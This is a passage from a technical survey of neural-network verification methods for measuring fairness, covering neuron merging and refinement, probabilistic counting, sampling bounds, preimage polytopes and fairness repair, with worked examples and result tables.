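Cutting at thresholds was faster than BoxQTE in three of these settings and took less than twice as long in three others. So the simple loop can work well on trees if it cuts where the model's output changes. The poor scaling that Zhao and colleagues report comes largely from cuts in the wrong places and from the tolerance.

No version of CegarQuant finished any of the 15 settings with a tolerance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tolerance makes the counterexamples harder to separate from the fair inputs. For example, suppose the loop cuts only at thresholds, and a single tree takes incomes from 0 to 100 and approves those above 50. With a tolerance of 1, only incomes between 49 and 51 fail the robustness test. The only threshold is 50, and cutting there leaves two regions, 0 to 50 and 50 to 100, which both contain counterexamples.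 With no thresholds left, the loop stops at a score of 0%, although the true score is 98%. Something like this probably happened on Adult. With a tolerance, the threshold version stopped after about 190 seconds and certified at most 1% of the domain, while random halving certified between 33% and 66%.

The number of unfinished runs makes CegarQuant look somewhat worse than it was. CegarQuant has no upper bound of its own while it runs, so the "gap" Zhao and colleagues report for an unfinished run is the distance from its lower bound to 100%, which includes inputs that really are unfair. On the Bank data without a tolerance, the version that switched from thresholds to random halving was unfinished after 600 seconds with a gap of 0.08. The true score is 91.83%, so it had already certified practically all of the fair inputs and was spending its remaining time on unfair ones. Random halving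 alone did fail there, certifying only about 36% of the domain and leaving a gap of 0.64.

CegarQuant's lower bound rose quickly at first and then slowed sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking regions, since each proof adds only the size of its region to the bound. The same effect appears in the box count, where each further gain requires many more proofs of much smaller regions.

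The comparison didn't include neural networks, and its results may not carry over to them. A tree ensemble has finitely many thresholds, so a loop that splits at them can reach an exact answer without a tolerance. The slanted boundaries of a ReLU network usually prevent this, which suggests that neural networks need more splitting. However, FairQuant's interval test on a small network is much faster than the general-purpose solver Z3, which CegarQuant used for every query.

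BoxQTE also takes longer on larger ensembles, because its work depends on the number of pairs of boxes and larger ensembles define far more boxes. On the law school data with a tolerance, it took between 540 and 557 seconds of its 600-second limit, so a slightly larger ensemble might have left it unfinished too.

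## Refining the model of the network instead of the input regions

The original loop from hardware design refined a model of the chip rather than dividing the chip's inputs. Several neural-network verifiers do something similar by merging neurons into a smaller network or improving the approximation of individual neurons. Repeatedly halving the input regions soon produces more regions than any computer can test, which raises the question of whether a measuring loop could refine its model of the network instead.

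### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, replace a network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's for the same input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds some limit, the original's can't either.

Two neurons can merge only if they are in the same layer and the same class. There are four classes, based on whether increasing the neuron's value raises or lowers the network's output and whether its outgoing weights are positive or negative. If a neuron fits more than one class, the method first replaces it with up to four copies. Each copy has the same incoming weights but keeps only the outgoing connections that fit its class. This doesn't change the network's output, but it can increase the 300 hidden neurons of an aircraft collision-avoidance network to 1,200. Merging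 as much as possible then leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

When neurons that raise the output merge, the new neuron takes the largest incoming weight from each source and the sum of the outgoing weights. When neurons that lower the output merge, it takes the smallest incoming weight from each source instead. The rule requires non-negative inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, and one can shift an input attribute with a known minimum so that it starts at zero.

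Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

$$a = \max(0,\ x_1 - 2x_2), \quad b = \max(0,\ 4x_1 - x_2), \quad c = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - 3x_2)$$

The output is $y = a + b + c$, and the property is that $y$ never exceeds 9.5. (The weights inside the brackets come from an example by Elboher and colleagues, and the rest is simplified.) All three units raise the output and have positive outgoing weights, so they can merge. The largest weight on $x_1$ is 4, the largest on $x_2$ is −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 3:

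$$\bar{y} = 3\max(0,\ 4x_1 - x_2)$$

For the input (1, 0), the merged network gives 12, which is above the limit. The original gives only 7, so this counterexample is spurious.

### Separating a merged neuron

The method now uses the counterexample to choose which unit to take out of the group. For each original unit and each of its incoming weights, it multiplies how much merging changed the weight by how much merging changed the unit's value on the counterexample. It then separates the unit with the largest product.

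Merging changed $a$'s weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 4 and its value from 1 to 4, so its product is 3 × 3 = 9. The largest product for $c$ is 2 × 2 = 4. For $b$ it is zero, because the merged unit has exactly $b$'s weights and value. The method therefore separates $a$, and the new network is

$$\bar{y} = a + 2\max(0,\ 4x_1 - x_2)$$

Its largest output is 9, which proves the property with two hidden units instead of three. The other possible separations would have given different results:

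| Network | Hidden units | Largest output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 | 7 |
| All three merged | 1 | 12 |
| $a$ separate | 2 | 9 |
| $b$ separate | 2 | 8 |
| $c$ separate | 2 | 10 |

Separating $b$ would have been best, even though it had the lowest product. The rule selects the units that merging distorted most and misses the unit that distorted them. A poor choice only slows the process, because every version still over-approximates the original network. The process must also end, since a finite number of separations restores the original.

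### Results on whole networks

Elboher and colleagues added merging to the exact solver Marabou and tested it on the aircraft networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the networks' safety rules, merging raised the number settled from 35 to 58. On the queries that both versions settled, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The copying added more neurons than the merging removed, so the final merged networks averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, but they were still easier to verify.

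On 900 queries about robustness around individual inputs, merging reduced the number settled from 893 to 805. It was much faster on most of the queries it settled, with a median time of 0.026 seconds, compared with 15.07 seconds without merging. So merging can answer a query almost immediately when a coarse model is enough, but it can take longer than solving the original query when the model needs many separations.

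Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced how much the copying enlarges the network. They class neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output, so a network at most doubles in size before merging. They also added a second way to remove neurons, called freezing, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if it raises the output and its lower bound if it lowers the output. In the three-unit example, $a$ never exceeds 1 and $c$ never exceeds 2, so freezing both leaves $b + 3$, which has only one hidden unit. Its largest output is 7, the same as the original's. Freezing works well here because the bounds are tight, and it works better on smaller regions.

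The tool can respond to a spurious counterexample by separating merged neurons or restoring frozen ones. It can't undo merges and freezes in an arbitrary order, because merging neurons in one layer changes the weights available for merging in the next. The tool therefore records which steps depend on others, and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

Liu and colleagues report that their tool was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier one on robustness queries for the aircraft networks with a tolerance of 0.01. It took 50 seconds on average, while two modes of the earlier tool took 629 and 1,373 seconds. All three settled at least 98% of the queries. With a tolerance of 0.04 and a limit of one hour, the new tool settled 886 of 900 queries, while the two older modes settled 327 and 233.

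The benefit over using Marabou alone depended on how hard the query was. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, merging and freezing raised the number of settled queries from 7 to 20 out of 25 at a tolerance of 0.05. At 0.02, Marabou alone settled all 25, and the extra steps increased the average time from 60 seconds to 100.

### Tightening the property as well

Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid having to separate merged units by changing the property's output limit along with the network. Their example has one input $x$ between 20 and 21, hidden units with values $10x$ and $x$, and outgoing weights of 3 and 4. The output runs from 680 to 714, and the property is that it never exceeds 800. Merging the two units gives $7 \times 10x = 70x$, which runs from 1,400 to 1,470, so every input appears to violate the property. The only possible separation restores the original network,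 so the time spent merging is wasted.

However, the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original. Cohen and colleagues therefore raise the limit for the merged network from 800 to 1,486. The merged output stays below the new limit, which proves the property without a separation.

There is a problem with this proof. Let $u$ be the computed upper bound on the original output, $l$ the computed lower bound on the merged output and $c$ the limit. If $l$ is greater than $u$, the new limit is $c + l - u$. The merged output is never below $l$, so it can stay within the new limit only if

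$$l \le c + l - u, \quad \text{that is,} \quad u \le c$$

But if $u \le c$, the original network's bound already proves the property, as in the example, where the bound of 714 is below 800. So raising the limit this way can't prove anything that the bounds alone don't prove.

In the experiments, the new tool still finished 2,674 queries, against 1,618 for the tool by Elboher and colleagues. It did much better on the aircraft networks (851 against 397) but worse on a 15-layer digit network (529 against 595). Some of the advantage probably came from queries that the bounds alone would have settled, and some may have come from moving faster past networks that were too coarse. The comparison didn't include a version that only computed the bounds, so it can't separate these effects.

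All these speed comparisons are now mostly of historical interest, because the best solvers of 2026 resolve every standard query about the aircraft networks within two minutes. Researchers have since used merging for other purposes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines abstraction with proofs that a separate program can check, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merged networks to compute provable explanations of individual predictions.

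### Refining one neuron at a time

A verifier can also keep the whole network and refine the approximation of selected ReLU units, instead of changing the number of neurons. It first approximates every unstable unit with a triangle, then treats a few units exactly by splitting them into their active and inactive cases. The difficulty is choosing which units to split, since each split can double the number of cases.

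Using spurious counterexamples to choose which units to refine didn't help Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*. Their existing verifier chose units by comparing the triangles in each layer after refining the previous layers. The new versions estimated how much each unit contributed to the network's output on a spurious counterexample, and combined this with the size of its triangle. Every version refined six units. The existing method proved nine out of nine true properties of aircraft networks. The two counterexample-guided versions involve random sampling, so they ran ten times on each property, and succeeded in 58 and 55 of 90 runs. Demarchi and Guidotti suggest that the new versions don't account for how refining one unit changes the triangles in later layers.

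*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) chooses which units to split without using a counterexample. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden values into the next step, so an approximation error at an early step can grow at every later one. When the initial bounds fail to prove robustness, the method finds the units whose intervals cross zero and ranks them with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction. It splits the top five in order of time, so that improvements at early steps carry over to later ones.

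In an illustrative example, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and a rival class has an upper bound of 0.21, so the rival might win. The most influential unit lies between −0.04 and 0.09 at the first step. Splitting it at zero gives two cases. The correct class's lower bound is 0.23 and the rival's upper bound is 0.19 in one case, and they are 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct class wins in both cases, which completes the proof.

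The experiments raised the tolerance in steps of 0.001 until the verifier failed without refinement, then tried refinement at that tolerance. With 16 hidden ReLU units, refinement completed 24 of 43 failed proofs for images cut into eight steps, and 18 of 50 for images cut into 32. For pen strokes, it completed 20 of 50 at 30 steps but only 5 of 50 at 45. It also worked on small LSTMs, a more complicated kind of recurrent network. Refinement always took longer than computing the initial bounds alone, and a successful refinement may extend the proven tolerance by only 0.001. The method is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to prove a network robust even when it is.

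### Narrowing down where the abstraction fails

In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) use the whole set of apparent violations instead of a single counterexample. They first bound the network with DeepPoly, a method that writes each unit's bounds as linear expressions. If that fails to prove the property, they assume the property is false, and the inputs and unit values that remain possible form the spurious region. They compute new bounds for this region with linear programming, which optimises under linear constraints, and run DeepPoly again with those bounds. If the region becomes empty, the property holds.

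Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two units:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + 2.5)$$

The property is that $y_2$ is always greater than $y_1$. The second unit is always active. The total entering the first runs from −2 to 2, so its triangle gives $y_1 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1$. Therefore

$$y_2 - y_1 \ \ge\ 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1.5$$

The right-hand side can be as low as −0.5, so the proof fails. But a violation would require it to be zero or less. Within the square, that is possible only if $x_1$ is at most 0 and $x_2$ is at most −2/3. On that smaller box, the constraints also limit the first unit's total to between −1/3 and 1, which gives a tighter triangle and a new bound:

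$$y_2 - y_1 \ \ge\ 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 + 2.25 \ \ge\ 0.25$$

There is no violation in the only place where one could have been, so the method shows without any cuts that the property holds on the whole square.

This method also produces a useful result when it can't finish the proof. After the first round in this example, any violation had to lie in a 1 by 1/3 box inside a square with an area of 4. The method had therefore proven the property for at least 11/12 of the square, while an ordinary region test would have certified none of it.

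Yang and colleagues use this to measure quantitative robustness, the share of a small region around one input that gets the same class as that input. For each other class they can't rule out, they compute the volume of the box that contains every point that might get that class. The sum of these volumes is an upper bound on the share of the region that gets a different class.

They tested this on three aircraft networks with five random inputs each. The tolerances were 0.02 to 0.06 above the largest tolerance at which DeepPoly could prove full robustness, and they cut each region into 32 parts in advance. Used alone, DeepPoly counts a part as robust only if it can prove the whole part robust. In over 90% of cases, the new method's upper bound on the misclassified share was at most half of DeepPoly's, and in over 75% it was less than a tenth.

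The linear programs are slow to solve, however. In ordinary robustness tests on digit networks, the method raised the number of proofs from 14 to 35 out of 50 on a network with 300 hidden neurons, but took 13 minutes on average. With 1,800 hidden neurons, the average was about two and a half hours. The implementation also ignores rounding errors.

### What a measuring loop could gain

Merging would not change which regions DeepGemini has to split, because Marabou already gives an exact result for each region, and merging with full refinement gives the same result, ideally sooner. Even if every fairness query ran 26 times faster, DeepGemini could complete fewer than five more rounds of halving in the same time when nearly every region needs splitting. The actual gain could be smaller, because queries become easier as regions shrink, and merging slowed Marabou down on the easiest digit queries.

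Merging is also harder when the query compares two individuals. Ignoring ties, the two-copy query has a counterexample if $\min(d, -d')$ can be positive, where $d$ and $d'$ are the copies' score differences. In a network that ignores gender, $d = d'$, so this minimum is $-|d|$, which is never positive but is very close to zero near the decision boundary. Merging can only raise the minimum, so even a small error there produces a spurious counterexample. The merged network would need the most separations near the boundary, where the loop already spends most of its time.

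Merging could still save work in regions far from the boundary. The merged network over-approximates the original over the whole domain, so a loop could build it once and use it for every region. Frozen constants also stay valid when a region is cut, because an upper bound for a region holds for each of its parts. Fairify already uses a simple form of freezing when it deletes units that are always inactive in a region, which is the same as freezing them at zero and loses no precision.

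Narrowing the violations to a smaller box could improve a score more directly, because the loop could certify part of a region without settling the rest. The size of that part depends on where the boundary crosses the region. Suppose the only possible violations in a square with sides from 0 to 1 lie along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.75$. They fit in the corner where both inputs are at least 0.75, so the loop could certify 15/16 of the square. If they lie along $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ instead, the line runs from one corner to the opposite one, and the smallest box around it is the whole square. With 12 influential attributes, the other 11 can often compensate for any value of the twelfth, so narrowing the box would remove little of the region. The boundary would also still cross the remaining boxes, so the number of regions would keep growing at the same rate.

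Elboher, Liu, Cohen and their colleagues all tested yes-or-no queries. Yang and colleagues measured a share, but only around single inputs and with a fixed set of 32 parts. *BaB-prob* (2025) puts neuron refinement inside a measuring loop. It repeatedly splits unstable units into negative and non-negative cases, tightening a bound on a probability until it can determine whether the probability meets a required level.

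Splitting neurons could suit fairness measurement when a network has many inputs but few neurons. The Adult network AC-8 has ten hidden neurons, so it has at most 1,024 activation patterns for each gender and about a million combinations for both. Once a combination is fixed, both outputs are linear in the other attributes, and no further neuron splits are needed. But each combination covers a 12-dimensional polytope, so the loop would still have to compute or bound its volume.

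## What to do when the loop does not settle enough of the domain

FairQuant left 80.87% of the domain undecided for the Adult network AC-5, and further splitting would take far too long to settle most of it. After a result like this, a user can accept a small chance of error, cover the domain with better shapes than boxes, or change the network itself. The right choice depends on what the score is for. A bank that wants to know roughly whether a network's score reaches 95% can accept much weaker evidence than a supplier who has promised a proof.

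### Sampling the undecided part

The option that takes the least compute is to test random applicants from the undecided regions. Each test involves picking a region with probability proportional to its size, picking a random applicant inside it, and running the network once for each value of the protected attribute. Let $q$ be the unknown share of the undecided part that is unfair.

Suppose first that all $n$ sampled applicants pass. If $q$ were at least $b$, each sample would pass with probability at most $1-b$, and all of them with probability at most $(1-b)^n$. Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability $\delta$ gives

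$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)}$$

For $\delta = 0.001$ and $b = 0.5\%$, $n$ is 1,379. After that many passes in a row, we can say with 99.9% confidence that less than 0.5% of the undecided part is unfair.

Usually some samples fail. If $k$ of them do, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|q - \frac{k}{n}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

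Take the German Credit network GC-3, for which FairQuant certified 58.44% of the domain and left 41.55% undecided. Suppose we draw 10,000 applicants from the undecided part and 2,100 fail. At 99% confidence the margin is 1.63 percentage points, so $q$ lies between 19.4% and 22.6%. The fair part of the undecided share adds to the certified share:

$$58.44\% + 41.55\% \times (1 - q)$$

These samples put the fairness score between 90.6% and 91.9%, with at most a 1% chance that the interval is wrong. The bank could therefore reject the network at a threshold of 95%. FairQuant's proven range, 58.44% to 100%, was too wide for the bank to accept or reject it.

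Sampling the whole domain instead would give a margin of 1.63 points on the score, compared with 0.68 points here, and would need nearly six times as many samples to reach the same margin. For AC-5, the certified share would save only about a third of the samples. The loop is worth running because it settles part of the answer with certainty, but anyone who just wants an estimate can skip it, since sampling takes so little compute.

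The samples have to be new, because FairQuant's own samples determine which regions it stops splitting, and reusing them would bias the estimate. An auditor should also fix the number of samples in advance and choose the random seed. Otherwise, a supplier could repeat the test until it gave a good result.

Sampling runs the deployed network, so unlike proof, it isn't affected by the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. Its margin of error also doesn't depend on the number of inputs, whereas splitting takes much more computation as that number grows. But sampling can't rule out unfairness in small parts of the domain. Even if 1,379 samples in a row from GC-3's undecided part passed, the network could still treat about 900 billion individuals unfairly.

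If the fairness property lets income vary within a tolerance, running the network twice is no longer enough to decide whether a sample is treated fairly. A local verifier can check each sample, and counting its "unknown" results as unfair keeps the lower bound on the score valid. Testing a few random counterparts is faster, but it can miss violations and overestimate the score.

A large sample also gives some idea of whether the inputs FairQuant leaves undecided are fair. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies on 100,000 random inputs from the full input space. For their Adult network with gender protected, only 0.65% of the inputs were unfair, which implies a score of about 99.3%. FairQuant's certified shares for its 12 Adult networks ranged from 19% to 91%. The researchers don't say which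 Adult network they used, so the figures can't be matched exactly, but most of FairQuant's undecided share on Adult is probably fair.

### Counting with a stated error probability

Several methods build sampling into the search. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proved that exact counting is #P-complete and introduced CountingProVe, a randomised way to bound the share of inputs that violate a property. CountingProVe samples violating inputs and cuts the domain at their median along one attribute, so each side contains about half of the violations. It keeps one side at random and repeats. After $s$ cuts, the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, and multiplying that count by $2^s$ gives an estimate for the whole domain.

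Suppose three cuts leave a tenth of the domain, and 20% of that piece violates the property. These violations make up 2% of the domain, so the estimate is 8 × 2% = 16%.

The estimate stays unbiased even when the cuts are uneven, because every violating input survives each random choice with probability ½. A single run can still be too high, so CountingProVe multiplies the estimate by $2^{-\beta}$. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an overestimate is then at most $2^{-\beta}$, and taking the smallest result of $t$ runs lowers this limit to $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the limit is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. Running the method on the negated property gives an upper bound.

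On a network with two inputs, CountingProVe took 42 minutes to place the violation rate between 19.7% and 22.6%, while an exact counter took 234 minutes to compute 20.78%. With five inputs, the exact counter did not finish within 24 hours, while CountingProVe took two to four hours.

Plain sampling gives a much narrower range in far less time. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to produce a range of 0.45% to 5.01%. In a later test of what appears to be the same network and property, sampling a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave a violation rate of 0.75%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.59% to 0.91% by Hoeffding's inequality. CountingProVe's exact count doesn't reliably help with violations too rare to sample, because the method reports the smallest of 350 estimates, and a single run that ends in a piece without violations makes the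 lower bound zero.

That million-sample test comes from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), where it serves as a reference for the paper's own method, ε-ProVe. ε-ProVe runs almost the same loop as FairQuant, but estimates each box's output range by running the network on $n$ random inputs and taking the lowest and highest outputs. It accepts a box as safe if that whole range is on the safe side.

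Unlike FairQuant's computed range, which always contains every output, the range estimated from samples is usually too narrow. The proof is therefore only probabilistic. With $n$ samples per box, at least a share $R$ of an accepted box is safe with probability $1 - R^n$. For $R = 99.5\%$, about 3,250 samples per box give 99.9% confidence that this holds for 10,000 boxes together, and the experiments used 3,500.

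| Network | Inputs | ε-ProVe: safe share | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% in 0.4 s | 79.1%, exact, in 234 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% in 60.6 s | 67.59%, sampled, in 0.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 97.47% in 26.9 s | 99.25%, sampled, in 0.6 s |

Up to 0.5% of each accepted box may be unsafe, so a lower bound on the safe share has to be multiplied by 0.995, which reduces 97.47% to 96.98%. The confidence calculation should also cover every box tested, including those later split, because each test is another chance to wrongly accept a box. At 3,500 samples per box, the 99.9% guarantee holds for up to about 41,000 tests.

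Plain sampling is again faster and more precise for estimating a share, but ε-ProVe also produces a list of boxes. An operator could let the network decide cases inside the boxes and send everyone else to a human. Applying ε-ProVe to fairness would require an output that is positive when both copies of the network agree, and none of its published tests do this. Boetius and colleagues call methods like ε-ProVe "probably sound". They report that their own two-sided verifier, whose bounds hold with certainty, compares favourably even with ε-ProVe.

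ε-ProVe can produce thousands of boxes, too many for a person to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, reduce the number with RF-ProVe. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains many shallow decision trees to separate the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. Each branch of a tree ends in a box. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only safe inputs and tests each with up to 1,379 new samples, discarding any box with a failure. Without this second test, about 3.5% of the volume it returned was wrong on two of three control tasks. With the test, the error was 0.3%.

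The stated 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. To have the same confidence in 1,000 candidate boxes together, the test would need about 2,760 samples per box. RF-ProVe also has a theorem about how much of the safe set it will find, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. At their tree depth, the theorem requires more than 1.4 million training samples even for two inputs. The reported coverage is estimated from a separate sample of 10,000 inputs, which is a good method because the boxes can overlap, and adding up their volumes would then overstate the total.

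*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both methods and takes probabilistic verification to recurrent networks.

### Covering the domain with polytopes

Boxes fit slanted decision boundaries badly. A different line of work, which Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska took up in 2024, uses polytopes to approximate a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given output. For fairness, one preimage would contain everyone whom both copies of the network approve, and another would contain everyone whom both refuse.

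A preimage method starts from linear bounds like those FairQuant computes. If a network's output over a box is at least $Ax + b$, then every input in the box with $Ax + b > 0$ has a positive output. FairQuant takes the minimum of this expression over the box, and the result is inconclusive if that minimum is negative. The preimage method instead keeps the part of the box where the expression is positive.

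The hiring network from the worked example shows how much this can gain. With fractional scores $x_1$ and years of experience $x_3$, the linear lower bounds that FairQuant's first test computes for women and for men are both positive when $x_1$ is above about $1.37 + 0.20x_3$. The network therefore accepts everybody in that area, which covers 78.1% of the domain. FairQuant's test certifies nothing from the same bounds, and after 25 tests FairQuant has certified only 71.875% of the domain. The true fairness score is 84.375%.

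The bounds can also prove unfairness. The women's lower bound is positive and the men's upper bound is negative in a thin triangle that covers 4.3% of the domain, at the high end of the experience range. A single round of bounds therefore places the score between 78.1% and 95.7%, while FairQuant's upper bound was still 100%.

For larger networks, one round of bounds is too loose, so *PREMAP* (2024) splits the problem and computes new polytopes for each part. The user can stop it at any time and keep a valid approximation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, PREMAP2, which usually splits unstable ReLU units instead of inputs. It chooses units mainly by how much relaxation error the split would remove, and it uses each split to tighten the bounds on earlier layers.

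PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. It also finished three times as many non-trivial problems within the ten-minute limit on images where an attacker can freely fill in a small patch, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels.

These methods prove that every input in a polytope has the required output, but they estimate the polytope's volume by sampling, so the share of the domain they report is known only with some level of confidence. PREMAP2 computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its samples, and at 2,000 samples most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. It can also weight the samples to represent a population, which Björklund and colleagues use to compare outcomes for different groups. If the weights vary a lot, a few samples dominate the estimate and the method needs many more samples.

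Marzari and colleagues compared three methods on Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task, with a goal of covering 90% of the preimage:

| Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before it reached the goal. The comparison doesn't include PREMAP2, which Björklund and colleagues tested on a narrower version of the same task. There it still exceeded the time limit of ten minutes, but made more progress than PREMAP.

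FairQuant users may be able to benefit from polytopes without a new tool. They could keep FairQuant's linear expressions and use sampling to estimate what share of each undecided region those expressions settle. This could raise the certified share without further splits, but nobody appears to have tested it on the Adult or German Credit networks.

### Exact counts for binarized networks

A binarized network has weights and unit values restricted to −1 and +1. If its inputs are also yes-or-no values, the network can be written as a logical formula, and a decision diagram can sometimes count the formula's solutions exactly. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input at a time and merges any two points where the remaining tests lead to the same results.

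A unit that outputs "yes" if at least 60 of 100 conditions hold has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. After each question, though, the diagram only has to keep track of how many conditions have held so far, so it needs at most about 5,000 points. A program can work backwards from the final answers to count how many inputs lead from each point to "yes".

To measure fairness, one would build a diagram for each value of the protected attribute and combine them into a diagram of the inputs on which they agree. Suppose a network approves men if they meet at least two of three conditions, but women only if they meet all three. The decisions differ when exactly two conditions hold, which happens in three of the eight possible combinations. The other five are fair, so the score is exactly 62.5%.

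Decision diagrams for whole networks can grow exponentially because they have to track many units at once. Numerical attributes such as income also have to be coded as a series of yes-or-no values. BDD4BNN, a 2021 tool by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, uses decision diagrams for this kind of counting. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* cites it but warns that converting an ordinary network to a binarized one generally doesn't preserve the inputs that violate a property. The operator would therefore have to deploy the binarized network for its exact score to apply.

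### Training a network to be fair

If the operator controls the network, changing it may be easier than measuring it. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start with a provably fair network and try to keep it fair while it learns. Its initial weights are close to zero, so before training it probably gives nearly everyone the same answer. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair over their whole domains, in 2 to 38 minutes each.

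During training, the method randomly changes the protected attribute in the examples. In the simplest case, gender is coded as −1 or +1 with equal probability. If the network ignores gender, the updates then raise its gender weights as often as they lower them, so these updates average zero. Training changes the other weights as usual.

On the test data, changing the protected attribute never changed a prediction in any of nine settings. With ordinary training, the share of people treated fairly ranged from 26% on law school data to 97% on census data. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, but on COMPAS it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took 2% longer than usual.

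However, Zhang and Sun claim a stronger guarantee than they prove. They prove that an update is *expected* to leave the network fair, but their final proposition is that the trained network is *guaranteed* to be fair. An update that is zero on average can still be nonzero for a particular batch. A batch of 64 examples contains exactly 32 of each gender value only about 10% of the time. The gender weights can therefore drift slightly away from zero, and the network may then treat a thin band of applicants near the decision boundary unfairly. Zhang and Sun checked the trained networks only on test data, which for German Credit means 200 people. By the earlier formula, 200 passes in a row establish with 99% confidence only that less than 2.3% of similar people are treated unfairly.

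Setting the gender weights in the first layer to exactly zero after training would give a real proof without a verifier. But this is the same as withholding gender from the network, so any disadvantage that comes through other attributes would remain. The experiments also don't include a network trained without the protected attribute, so they don't show whether randomising it is any better than leaving it out.

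### Repairing an existing network

Retraining from scratch may be impossible if the network came from somebody else. Ma and colleagues' tool, ProF, repairs an existing network using 100 sample applicants and up to 500 training examples. It groups each applicant with everyone who differs only in the protected attribute or, if a tolerance is set, also slightly in another attribute. It first adjusts the earlier layers so that the network represents the people in each group more similarly. It then makes the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives each group a single decision.

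The paper's example has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output $1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2$, which must stay at or above zero for one group of similar applicants. Each unit can reach 14, so interval bounds allow a total of 28 and would require changing both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036. But no applicant makes both units reach 14. Linear bounds in terms of the inputs limit the total to 19.6, so weights of −0.051 are enough. Tighter bounds therefore allow a smaller repair, and in the experiments they also preserved more accuracy.

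ProF removed all unfairness around the 100 applicants in every setting, in 18 seconds on average. For the rest of the input space, the evidence comes from 100,000 random inputs:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Unfair before | Unfair after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, gender | 0.65% | 0.12% | 85.24% | 82.50% |
| Bank, age | 6.67% | 1.31% | 89.53% | 89.35% |
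| COMPAS, age | 10.94% | 0.96% | 73.85% | 70.28% |
| German Credit, gender | 7.43% | 0.00% | 72.67% | 69.67% |

The repaired German Credit network is about as accurate as one that classifies every applicant as a good risk, so it may have become fair by giving almost everyone the same answer. The network repaired for age has exactly the same accuracy and also shows 0.00% unfairness.

The proof covers very little. With gender protected and no tolerance, 100 applicants and their counterparts are only 200 inputs, which the network can be run on directly. Testing random inputs may also understate how much discrimination remains. Ma and colleagues used four tools that actively search for discriminatory inputs, and on average the tools found 5% to 16% as many in the repaired networks as in the originals. For Adult with race protected, one tool still found 74% as many. After a repair, the operator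 should run the measuring loop again and sample whatever it leaves undecided.

### Matching the method to the need

| Need | Method | What the result guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty, few inputs | Two-sided branch and bound | Bounds that always hold |
| Certainty about which inputs are fair | Polytopes (PREMAP2) | Every input in a polytope is fair, but its volume is an estimate |
| Speed | Sampling the undecided part | An interval with a stated chance of error |
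| Many inputs | Sampling | The same, with a margin that doesn't grow with the number of inputs |
| A short list of mostly fair regions | RF-ProVe | A stated chance that a region contains more unfairness than allowed |
| An exact score for a binarized network | Decision diagrams | The exact share, if the diagram stays small enough |
| A fairer network | Fair training or ProF, then a new measurement | No whole-domain guarantee until the new measurement |
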